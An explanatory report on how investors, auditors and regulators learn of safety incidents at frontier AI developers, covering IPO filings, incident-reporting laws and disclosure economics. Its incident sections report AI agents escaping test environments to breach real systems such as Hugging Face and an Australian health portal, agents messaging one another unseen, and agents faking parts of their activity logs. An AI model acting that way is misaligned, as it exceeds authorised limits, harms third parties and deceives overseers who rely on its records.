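# What shareholders, auditors and other financial overseers can learn about safety incidents at frontier AI developers

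## The developers, their safety disclosures and the outsiders with money at stake

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They occasionally have safety incidents, in which a model causes harm or comes close to it, acts outside the scope its operators authorised, or helps somebody do serious harm. Most of what outsiders learn about an incident comes from the developer, which runs the tests, holds the logs and decides how much to publish.

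People with money in a company have some other ways to learn about it. A company that sells shares to the public must describe its business and risks under penalty of law, open its accounts to an independent accountant, and answer to shareholders at meetings and sometimes in court. Legislators made these rules to protect investors from fraud and mismanagement, with public safety at most a side benefit. But safety incidents also cost money, and Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, listed the ways in a Morningstar interview, *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*: legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployments and lost trust among business customers. He advised investors to search Anthropic's share-sale documents for "material" safety incidents. In securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably take it into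 account.

### Who can own a frontier developer

At the start of 2026, ordinary investors could buy shares in Google, Meta or Microsoft, where AI was one business among several, but they could not invest directly in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. By late November, two of those three had gone public through an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public.

| Developer | Status in late November 2026 | Who can own shares |
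|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | On Nasdaq since 19 November 2026 | Any investor |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, on Nasdaq since 12 June 2026 | Any investor, by buying SpaceX as a whole |
| Google | Part of Alphabet, on Nasdaq since 2004 | Any investor, by buying Alphabet as a whole |
| Meta | On Nasdaq since 2012 | Any investor |
| Microsoft | On Nasdaq since 1986 | Any investor |
| OpenAI | Private; announced a confidential draft filing on 8 June 2026; no listing expected before 2027 | Its nonprofit parent, staff, and private investors such as Microsoft and SoftBank |
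| Zhipu | On the Hong Kong exchange since 8 January 2026 | Any investor with access to that market |
| MiniMax | On the Hong Kong exchange since 9 January 2026 | Any investor with access to that market |

The Business Times' *China’s cash-hungry tech firms rush to tap Hong Kong markets* described the two Chinese companies as the first large-model startups anywhere to go public, at a time when their American rivals released only a few operating figures. Zhipu had to disclose in its prospectus that it took in 191 million yuan in the first half of 2025 and lost 2.4 billion. Both companies answer to Hong Kong's regulators and file nothing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), so American disclosure rules do not apply to their Hong Kong shares.

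xAI reached the market inside a much larger company. Elon Musk's SpaceX acquired it on 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and xAI had itself taken over the social network X the year before. Somebody who wants a stake in xAI therefore buys rockets and satellite internet as well. The satellite business Starlink brought in nearly 70% of SpaceX's revenue in 2025, while the AI segment lost $6.4 billion, as Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* noted. The same holds for Google inside Alphabet, and it has a consequence for disclosure: an incident that would shake a stand-alone developer may look small beside the whole group's accounts.

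Anthropic comes closest to a pure case. It raised $81.3 billion by selling about 980 million shares at $83 each, according to The Tech Portal. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reported that the company set aside up to 20% of the offering for individual investors. Amazon and Google each held a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, so an Alphabet shareholder has an interest in two frontier developers. Anthropic's new public shareholders cannot outvote its founders, just as SpaceX's cannot outvote Musk.

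OpenAI announced its draft IPO filing because it expected the news to leak, and added that some of its plans would probably be easier to carry out as a private company, according to Fortune's *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’* (2026). Accounts differ on why the IPO was later delayed. The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* relayed a New York Times report from June that chief executive Sam Altman was holding out for a trillion-dollar valuation. *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) reported that in September Altman gave safety as the reason and ruled out going public in 2026. Both accounts may be true, but outsiders have no public filing to check them against.

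OpenAI and Anthropic are also public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public benefit. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. This legal form gives directors room to spend money on safety but does not oblige them to publish more about it.

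### What developers publish about safety

A safety disclosure is anything a developer tells outsiders, voluntarily or because the law requires it, about its models' risks, tests, safeguards or incidents. Most disclosures take one of a few forms.

Developers usually release a system card with a new model. The card describes what the model can do, which dangerous abilities the developer tested for (such as help with hacking or biological weapons), how the model misbehaved in testing, and which safeguards the developer added. A safety framework is a standing policy in which the company names the capability levels it considers dangerous and commits to particular safeguards at each level. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. A risk report is broader than a system card and presents the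 developer's case for how much danger its systems pose with their current safeguards. Developers write incident reports after something has gone wrong, and they published several in 2026. A good incident report includes a timeline, a cause and a list of repairs.

The developer's own staff write all of these disclosures. Outside testers, such as the nonprofit METR or the British government's AI Security Institute, examine some models before release, and developers often print a summary of what they found. This is a real but narrow check, because the developer generally chooses the tester and sets its access and time, and the tester is responsible only for its own experiments, not for the whole document. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a framework and to report on new frontier models, but the companies still write these documents themselves.

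### What a company files when it sells shares

Financial disclosures follow a stricter routine. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public files a registration statement with the SEC, usually on Form S-1. Its main part is the prospectus, the document buyers are supposed to rely on. SpaceX's prospectus covers risk factors, the planned use of the money, the business, management and its pay, dealings with insiders, the terms of the shares, and the audited accounts.

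A company planning to go public may submit a draft registration statement confidentially to the SEC, whose staff read it and send back questions. As AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explained, the company must publish the registration statement and every earlier confidential draft at least 15 days before its road show, the meetings at which it pitches the shares to investors. Outsiders can then compare the drafts to see which warnings the company added or softened.

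Anthropic submitted its draft registration statement to the SEC confidentially on 1 June and made the filing public on 26 October. In its notice that day, Anthropic (2026) said that nobody could yet buy the shares because the registration statement had not taken effect. The filing's accounts stopped at the end of June, and some readers suspected the company of hiding its third quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought this unrealistic because 26 days was too little time to prepare full statements after the quarter ended, and expected the figures in the next amendment. Anthropic supplied them on 2 November and published a price range on 10 November, and trading began on 19 November. SEC staff could therefore read the draft's account of Anthropic's risks nearly five months before the filing became public. The public then had a little over three weeks to read the filing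 before the shares traded. OpenAI's June draft is still confidential.

After listing, the company files reports on a regular schedule. The annual report, Form 10-K, contains the year's audited accounts and an updated description of the business, its risks and its important lawsuits. Form 10-Q covers each of the first three quarters more briefly, with unaudited figures. Form 8-K, the current report, covers specified events that investors should learn about promptly, such as the departure of a chief executive or a change of auditor, and is usually due within four business days. Anthropic's first annual report will be due in early 2027.

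### The outsiders and what they can ask for

Public shareholders have the widest set of claims. The company must give them these reports and, if their shares carry votes, let them vote on matters that shareholders decide. Its directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the company and to its shareholders as a group.

Investors in a private company mostly get the information they negotiated for. A large investor may have secured regular accounts or a board seat, while an employee with a few shares may receive very little. The general ban on fraud also covers sales of private shares. That matters at OpenAI, which was preparing a tender offer (an organised purchase of existing holders' shares) while it stayed private, according to Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO*. Buyers and sellers in such a deal have to judge the price without a public prospectus.

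Underwriters are the banks that bring new shares to market. Twenty-two of them worked on Anthropic's offering, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Before the sale, the company owes them honest answers and access to its records and managers. They have reason to use that access because investors can sue them over a false prospectus. They lose most of it once the sale is over.

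Insurers can expect companies to answer truthfully when they apply for cover and to promptly report anything that might lead to a claim. In other industries, insurers have used this information to press for safer practices. However, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that damages from a catastrophic incident might be too large to insure, as International Business Times also reported. If no insurer will cover that risk, none will collect this information about it.

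Lenders rely on the loan agreement, which typically requires the borrower to provide regular accounts and notice of any default. In AI, the lender is often also a supplier to the developer. Rolfes described large cloud companies that finance the developers who rent their computers, and said that Nvidia, the chipmaker, was backing debt for OpenAI's building projects while OpenAI agreed to buy its chips. Such a lender probably knows more about the developer than a bank would, but it also has more to lose from bad news about a customer.

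Listed companies must make complete and truthful filings to the SEC, whose enforcement staff can compel documents and testimony. The SEC does not judge whether a company is a good investment, let alone whether its technology is safe. SpaceX had to state on the cover of its prospectus that the SEC had neither approved the shares nor judged whether the prospectus was accurate, and that claiming otherwise is a crime.

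Two very different professions share the word "audit". A financial-statement auditor is an independent accountant who examines whether a company's accounts present its finances fairly. The law requires a listed company to hire one every year. The company must give the auditor its books and its managers' explanations. The auditor then gives shareholders and the board an opinion under detailed professional standards, and a public overseer inspects the audit firms. A safety auditor examines a developer's safety practices or claims against stated criteria. The developer must give a safety auditor only what their contract or a particular statute requires, and the profession has no settled standards comparable to those of accounting.

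Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told the Associated Press that once a company goes public "people are checking your balance sheet". A balance sheet will show an incident if it led to a settlement, a fine or a large repair bill. But if a model escaped its test environment and the clean-up took engineers a few days, the accounts may contain no visible trace of it. An auditor can therefore correctly approve the accounts in a year when the developer's system cards were badly wrong.

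### Missing information and missing rights

Outsiders face two separate obstacles. The developer sometimes knows about an incident, or the weakness behind it, when they do not. They also sometimes lack the legal right to demand that information, or the standing to sue over it. Standing is the right to bring a particular claim before a court.

A person who bought Anthropic shares on the first day may have standing to sue over a false statement in the prospectus, but standing is of little use if the person never learns the statement was false. An outside tester may know exactly how a model failed but have no claim on the company, and may also be bound by a confidentiality agreement. Most members of the public, who would bear much of the harm from a serious incident, have neither a shareholder's rights nor a tester's knowledge.

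Information about a developer sometimes becomes public through other parties. OpenAI's audited 2025 loss of $39 billion came out in a Financial Times report rather than a company filing, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI IPO Timeline Slips*. While Anthropic was still private, other companies had to mention it in their reports. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors counted 999 SEC filings that named Anthropic between 1 January and 17 July 2026. Partners and investors file such facts because the sums matter to them, so their filings are far more likely to reveal contracts and valuations than a failed safeguard.

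More disclosure by developers would help with missing information but would not help anyone who lacks standing. Buying shares can give an investor certain rights without making that investor better informed. The obstacles also reinforce each other. American courts expect shareholders who allege fraud to set out specific facts at the start of the case, generally before they can force the company to hand over documents. An investor with the right to sue may therefore lose for lack of the records the suit was meant to obtain.

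## How the safety incidents of 2026 became known

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents from four frontier developers broke into outside organisations' computer systems. An agent is a model that works through a long task, running code or logging in to services, without asking a person to approve each step. In most of these cases the agents were taking tests of their hacking skills, so the developer or its testing contractor had the fullest record of what happened.

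The table shows when each party learned of the main cases. For an investor, the important gap is between the day the developer learned of an incident and the day the public did. During that time, the company could sell shares to people who knew less than it did.

| Case | When it happened | Developer knew | Injured party told | Public learned | What prompted disclosure | Developer listed then? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
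| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July, after finding the breach itself | 16 July (the breach), 21 July (OpenAI's part) | The victim's own announcement | No |
| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September | Australia's prime minister | No |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | Late July at the latest | – | 30 July | Anthropic's own announcement | No |
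| Meta model breaches an outside system | – | Late July at the latest | – | Early August | Meta's own announcement | Yes |
| Google's Gemini breaches three companies | May | End of July | Before 18 September | 18 September | Questions from the Wall Street Journal | Yes, through Alphabet |

### OpenAI's two cases

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The intruders were OpenAI's agents, which were looking for the answers to a hacking test.

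OpenAI did not know this either. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a concerned customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later, a security alert led OpenAI staff to stop the test. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service, and they contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

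OpenAI therefore linked the intrusion to its agents nine days after it began, and told the public one day later. The disclosure was quick, but OpenAI had little to gain from silence because the victim had already published, the police had a complaint, and Hugging Face held evidence that pointed to OpenAI.

The 20 July date also makes OpenAI look somewhat better than it should, because its staff had seen warning signs weeks earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledged that in late May an internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission and leave messages for one another. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the managers handling it did not understand what those messages meant. They blocked some routes, rebuilt the affected system and restarted the tests, and the attack followed within days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning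 signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counted several such missed warnings. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reported that an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, later found that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event, though researchers thought the probing went beyond what its August report described.

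"When the developer knew" can mean the day an employee first saw something odd or the day managers understood it. In this case the two dates are about eight weeks apart, and outsiders learned the earlier date only because OpenAI published it.

The Medicare case took much longer to come out. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got past blocks on a statistics portal of Australia's public health insurance scheme and read non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructed the dates from emails later tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of old test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed the public tip-off inbox of Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal. In New York on 23 September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach and complained about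 the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that its agent had opened patient records.

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counted from 18 June, the American date of the breach, to 10 September, the Australian date of the email. The gap is 83 days if both dates come from the same country's calendar. Up to eight weeks passed before OpenAI recorded what its agent had done. The four weeks between that record and the email are harder to excuse, because OpenAI by then knew which agency to warn.

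Australia was responsible for most of the final two weeks of delay, between the email and the announcement. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day and first read the message about a day and a half after it arrived. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email. Meanwhile, the agency's security chief wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing without mutual consent. A victim with something to be embarrassed about may want to keep an incident quiet as much as the developer does, so investors cannot count on victims to disclose it.

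On 16 September, between the email and the announcement, OpenAI published a framework for reporting model misalignment (roughly, behaviour its developer did not intend), along with six earlier cases. The Medicare breach was not among them. Tom's Hardware explained that incidents affecting a third party go on a "Slow Track", where OpenAI aims to publish a first notice as soon as possible but sets no fixed date. The flexible timing has a good reason, since announcing a security hole before its owner has closed it makes it easier for others to exploit. But it also means that the cases with an injured party, which are the most likely to cost the company money, may come out last.

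### Four developers and one testing firm

Irregular, an Israeli company, tests models' hacking abilities for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. In the Google test, Gemini had to extract information from an invented company that happened to share its name with a real one. Irregular had unintentionally left the test connected to the internet. Gemini guessed passwords until it got into a real company's system, and in two other runs it found login details in public code repositories and used them elsewhere. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Irregular as saying that the same security problems led to the similar incidents at other developers, and that all the relevant developers heard about them in late July.

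Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations in tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Meta disclosed its case in early August. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September, according to Reuters's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

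Google said nothing publicly about the break-ins for about seven weeks, until the Wall Street Journal asked. According to Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026), Google had decided that the break-ins did not need to be disclosed because they caused no harm, and it compared them to a "bug bounty" programme, in which companies reward researchers for reporting security flaws. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reported that Google also did not class them as misalignment, because Gemini stopped each time it identified the target as real.

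Google's argument has some merit. Gemini arguably behaved better than one of Anthropic's models, which carried on after it suspected that its target was a real company. But a bug bounty requires the target's consent, and none of the three companies had given it. Jack Cable, who runs the security firm Corridor, objected that the wider problem was models going outside their bounds and carrying out real cyberattacks. Investors could not weigh either view until a newspaper uncovered the story.

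Google said it had informed the three companies and federal authorities of the break-ins, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*. It did not say when, but some officials probably learned of them before Alphabet's shareholders did.

These cases allow a fairer comparison than any others from 2026, because the developers used the same tester and heard about the same flaw at about the same time. Being publicly listed does not explain who disclosed first, since Meta and Alphabet were both listed and Meta disclosed weeks before Alphabet. Anthropic was still private but had already submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC. That may have made it more careful to disclose the facts early, or it may have had nothing to do with the decision.

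Shareholders can look at Alphabet's and Meta's quarterly reports and earnings calls for July to September to see how the companies treated the breach financially. If the companies did not mention it there, that would be only weak evidence of concealment, because such a breach costs companies of their size very little.

### Disclosures by choice and under pressure

Anthropic and Meta announced their own cases, and OpenAI announced six of its own on 16 September. The other cases became known through the Australian government, the Wall Street Journal, and Hugging Face, which was the victim in one of them. Outside researchers and reporters also linked OpenAI's agents to activity on a dormant German wiki and to an attack on RubyGems, a repository of software packages. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI acknowledged some of these incidents only after others had published them.

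It is hard to tell, though, whether a developer disclosed an incident by choice or under pressure. Anthropic spoke nine days after OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face attack, when reporters were already looking for similar cases and a contractor that worked for its competitors knew about the flaw. A company that expects the news to come out has good reason to announce it first. Equally, a developer that speaks only after a journalist calls may not have been hiding anything. In the RubyGems case, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's staff had not realised at first that their own AI was responsible.

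The average delay in these cases is a poor guide to the typical delay, because the table includes only incidents that became known. If a developer never noticed a breach, or noticed and told nobody, the case is missing and its delay is still growing, so the true average is longer, perhaps by a lot. The cases are also connected. One contractor's mistake lay behind several of them, and the Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to search billions of old runs. The cluster of disclosures between July and September may therefore reflect harder searching as much as worse behaviour by the models.

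These few cases show that a listed company can know for seven weeks that its model broke into three businesses and not tell its shareholders. They also show that a developer can fail to notice for weeks that its agent entered a government system, and that the government can fail to notice too. There are too few cases to tell how often such things happen, or whether a stock-market listing makes a developer more open.

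Even after a developer admits to an incident, it largely controls which details become public. OpenAI let two outside groups investigate the agents' behaviour, but the groups agreed not to examine how well the company had responded, as Mission Local reported. Members of Congress asked for key records and got little. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation, which may produce more because he can go to court.

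### What developers must report to safety regulators

None of these disclosures came from a mandatory incident report. California and the European Union already require such reports in some circumstances, and New York will do so from January 2027. In all three places the report goes to a government office, not to the public.

| Rules | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
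| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | A "critical safety incident": mostly death, injury or catastrophe, plus some dangerous deception by a model | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; law enforcement for the 24-hour report | An annual summary without names |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same definition | 72 hours | State authorities, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Annual reports by that office |
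| European Union, AI Act (for the most capable general-purpose models) | A "serious incident": death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or violation of fundamental rights | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Reports are confidential |

California's law applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold meant to cover only the largest models. A large developer that fails to report an incident risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), so an investor who suspects that a developer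 has withheld a report has no claim under this law.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, checked the Hugging Face attack against it. Three of the four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The attack did nothing of the kind. The fourth category requires no injury, but it has several conditions, all of which must hold:

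- The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
- It did so outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour.
- It did so in a way that showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena thought the second condition was arguably met, because the test was meant to measure hacking skill inside a closed environment. They were unsure about deception, since nobody outside OpenAI knew in July whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They thought the risk of catastrophe was the hardest to establish.

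On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Later that month, METR found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes the case for deception much stronger. The law's condition about catastrophic risk may still have excluded the attack. But the sequence shows a weakness in the law's design, because whether a developer must report depends on facts that often emerge only from an investigation, which the developer usually conducts.

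If the law had covered such cases, regulators would have learned of them well before investors did. With 15 days to report from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to tell California about the Medicare breach by 27 August, two weeks before it wrote to Australia and almost four weeks before the public knew. Google's report would have been due in mid-August, about five weeks before its public confirmation. Both deadlines would have run from the developer's discovery of the breach, so the law would not have shortened the weeks in which nobody had noticed it.

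A report under the California law must give the date, why the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally, according to the text of the code at Counsel Stack. The public cannot obtain these reports through public-records requests, according to a forum summary, *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. The office's annual account to the governor and legislature combines the reports and removes the names, so an investor reading it could learn that incidents had happened but not which developers had them.

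Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Only staff with a specific need may read these summaries. The duty could be important because OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. California may hold a written account of the risks from such a model while the company's shareholders do not know it exists.

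New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law, SB 315, use the same definition, as Arnold and Llerena noted, so both would probably have missed the same incidents. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. The state would learn sooner under this shorter deadline, but only about incidents that meet the definition.

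The European rules come closest to covering the events of 2026. The AI Act requires only that developers report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, a category that includes cyberattacks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta declined. The five-day deadline seems to apply to the Hugging Face attack insofar as it involved GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sold commercially. It is less clear whether the deadline applies to the internal research model, because the Act's duties cover models on the European market. The AI Office must keep reports confidential, so an investor could not tell from its silence whether it had received one.

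In August, OpenAI asked California to widen SB 53. It proposed requiring developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) still listed the handling of incident information among the choices California had to make, and urged the state to make sure it receives enough detail about serious cases.

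Arnold and Llerena also want wider reporting triggers, but with firm confidentiality, so that companies do not avoid looking for problems for fear of having to publish them. This is sensible for public safety, but it would widen the gap between what the state and shareholders know, because only the state would hear of more incidents. Shareholders might still benefit indirectly, because a developer can hardly claim that it did not know about an incident if a court or the SEC obtains the dated report it sent to a regulator.

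## Why managers disclose bad news or hold it back

No safety regulator made developers publish the incidents of 2026, so managers mostly decided whether and when to disclose them. Economists have studied such choices for more than forty years. In their models, a manager knows something about the company's value that investors do not, and wants the share price to be as high as possible. The models are simple, but they help an investor judge how much to worry when a developer discloses nothing.

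### Why silence should give a manager away

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that managers would disclose bad news even if no law required it. Suppose investors think a company may be worth anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and its manager knows and can prove the true figure. If all managers in this position kept quiet, investors would pay the average, 50. Managers whose companies are worth more than 50 would therefore prove it. Only companies worth less than 50 would then stay silent, and investors would pay just 25 for them. Managers of companies worth between 25 and 50 would then disclose too, which would lower the price of a silent company to 12.5. This process, which economists call unravelling, would continue until only the manager of a worthless company had nothing to gain by disclosing.

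*Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith's course notes from Stanford, gives a short proof that the process cannot stop halfway. The price of a silent company must equal the average value of all silent companies. But managers stay silent only if their companies are worth less than that price, so the average must also be less than the price. The two can be equal only at the very bottom of the range of company values.

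This argument holds only if disclosure costs the company nothing, the manager can prove what they say, and investors know that the manager has something to report. Safety incidents often fail the first and last conditions, so investors cannot assume the worst whenever a frontier developer is silent.

### When disclosure is costly

In a 1983 paper, Robert Verrecchia changed the first condition by adding a cost to disclosure. The cost might be the expense of verifying the information, or the harm done when competitors learn from it. Suppose that disclosing costs the company 10 in the example above. Managers then disclose only if their companies are worth more than 20, and investors pay 10 for a company that doesn't disclose. A company worth 18 would be worth only 8 after disclosing, so its manager stays silent and investors pay 10. In this example the cutoff is always twice the cost, so nobody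 discloses if the cost reaches 50.

Smith notes that critics often fault this model for assuming that the cost of disclosure is the same whatever the news is. For a safety incident, the cost probably rises with severity, because a worse incident brings larger claims and closer attention from regulators. Managers would then have the most reason to stay silent about the most severe incidents, which are the ones outsiders most need to know about.

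### When investors cannot tell what the manager knows

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) explains why a manager might withhold bad news even when disclosure costs nothing. Managers sometimes have nothing to report and can't prove it, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one who has no news.

In the same example, the company's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, but the manager learns it only with probability p. Investors know p but cannot tell whether the manager knows the value. A manager who knows it discloses any value above some cutoff T and hides any value below it. At the cutoff, the manager must be indifferent between disclosing and staying silent, so T must equal the price investors pay for a company that discloses nothing.

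That price is an average over two groups. Uninformed managers make up a share 1 − p of all managers, and their companies are worth 50 on average. Informed managers who hide bad news make up a share p × T/100, and their companies are worth T/2 on average. Setting the combined average equal to T gives:

T = [(1 − p) × 50 + p × (T/100) × (T/2)] ÷ [(1 − p) + p × (T/100)]

This simplifies to:

T = 100 × √(1 − p) ÷ (1 + √(1 − p))

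If p is 0.5, the cutoff is 41.4. A manager who knows the company is worth 30 stays silent and gets a price of 41.4, while a manager who knows the company is worth 45 discloses that value. If p is 0.9, the cutoff drops to 24.0, and the manager whose company is worth 30 discloses that value too.

| Chance that the manager is informed (p) | Cutoff, and price of a silent company | Chance that a silent manager is hiding bad news | Chance, before anyone speaks, that the manager will have bad news and hide it |
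|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48.7 | 5% | 5% |
| 50% | 41.4 | 29% | 21% |
| 90% | 24.0 | 68% | 22% |
| 99% | 9.1 | 90% | 9% |

For an investor in a frontier developer, p is roughly the chance that managers would know about an incident if one had happened. Proof that a developer monitors its models closely therefore makes its silence stronger evidence that managers are hiding something. Silence means almost nothing at p = 0.1, but at p = 0.99 it nearly always means that the manager is hiding something. *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, a later paper by Dye, reaches a related result for cases where some investors can find out whether the company has received information. The more likely those investors are to know, the more bad news the company discloses.

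The last column of the table shows that the chance that a manager hides bad news hardly changes when p rises from 50% to 90%, because each informed manager hides less but more managers have bad news to hide. Better monitoring reduces the total amount of hidden news only when the monitoring is close to complete.

Investors have had good reason to assume that p is well below 1. OpenAI, for example, missed warning signs for weeks before the Hugging Face attack. Such failures make it more plausible that a developer is silent because its managers don't know about a problem. Events at other companies can raise the estimate. After Anthropic and Meta announced their break-ins, an investor who knew that the same contractor tested Google's models had reason to suspect that Google's managers had been told something similar.

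This suspicion hurts honest managers. At p = 0.9, a company whose manager knows nothing sells for 24, although such companies are worth 50 on average. Such a company would gain from any credible way to show that it had looked for incidents and found none.

### What the models leave out

The manager in Dye's model either tells the truth or says nothing, perhaps because an auditor or the threat of a lawsuit rules out lying. A developer can also announce an incident but leave out the most embarrassing detail, or publish a true account that few investors understand. Investors in the model never discover hidden news for themselves, whereas outsiders exposed several of the 2026 incidents.

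The manager in the model cares only about today's share price. That may fairly describe a manager shortly before a share sale, but it fits less well for the directors of a public benefit corporation or anyone who expects to run the company for another ten years. Smith points out that managers often disclose bad news, and cites a 2020 study in which Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma found more bad-news forecasts than these models can explain. Managers may want a reputation for openness, fear being sued for disclosing late, or worry about how customers will react in the long run.

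### Evidence that managers hold bad news back

Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne tested Dye's idea on 276 cyberattacks against US listed companies between 2010 and 2015 (*Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). In 143 cases, the company announced the attack before or when outsiders discovered it. In 47, an outsider revealed the attack after the company had known about it for at least two days. In the other 86, the company treated the attack as immaterial once it was public.

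Share prices fell by 0.72% on average in the month after a company announced an attack itself, and by 3.56% in the month after an outsider exposed one that the company had withheld. The researchers concluded that companies hide their worse attacks. They also used Dye's model to estimate how suspicious investors must be before managers disclose an attack. In the model, the largest loss that a manager will disclose equals the average hidden loss multiplied by the chance that a silent company is hiding an attack. If disclosed losses are spread evenly between zero and that largest loss, the largest is twice the average, or 1.44%. Dividing this by the average hidden loss of 3.56% gives an estimate that managers disclose an attack once investors see at least about a 40% chance that one has happened.

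The estimate is rough. When an outsider exposes a hidden attack, the share price may fall partly because investors now distrust the managers or expect lawsuits. If so, the attacks themselves lowered share prices by less than 3.56%, and the true figure for suspicion is higher than 40%. The more direct evidence on severity is also fairly weak. Withheld attacks averaged 4.9 on an index from 0 to 10 and disclosed ones averaged 4.3, a difference that is not statistically significant by the usual standard. The study could not include attacks that nobody ever exposed.

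Companies may hide their worst attacks, which would have hurt the share price more even if disclosed. These figures therefore do not show that hiding an attack costs a company five times as much as disclosing it.

The companies that withheld news of attacks had weaker governance and fewer financial analysts following them, 10 on average against 14 for those that disclosed. But the companies that called their attacks immaterial had the most analysts, nearly 19 on average, so the many analysts following a company like Alphabet may not bring incidents out. Google treated the Gemini break-ins much as these companies treated their attacks. Many of these companies were probably right that their attacks were minor, but the researchers suspected that companies often cite immateriality to justify silence when they really want to avoid lawsuits.

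Managers seem to delay more ordinary bad news as well. In *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009) reasoned that if managers let good news leak early but hold back bad news, share prices should move more when bad news comes out than when good news does. They found this pattern and concluded that managers delay bad news on average. They studied dividend changes and managers' forecasts, according to *The Effect of News*, a university review of the paper. The evidence is indirect, because investors might react more strongly to bad news even when it arrives on time.

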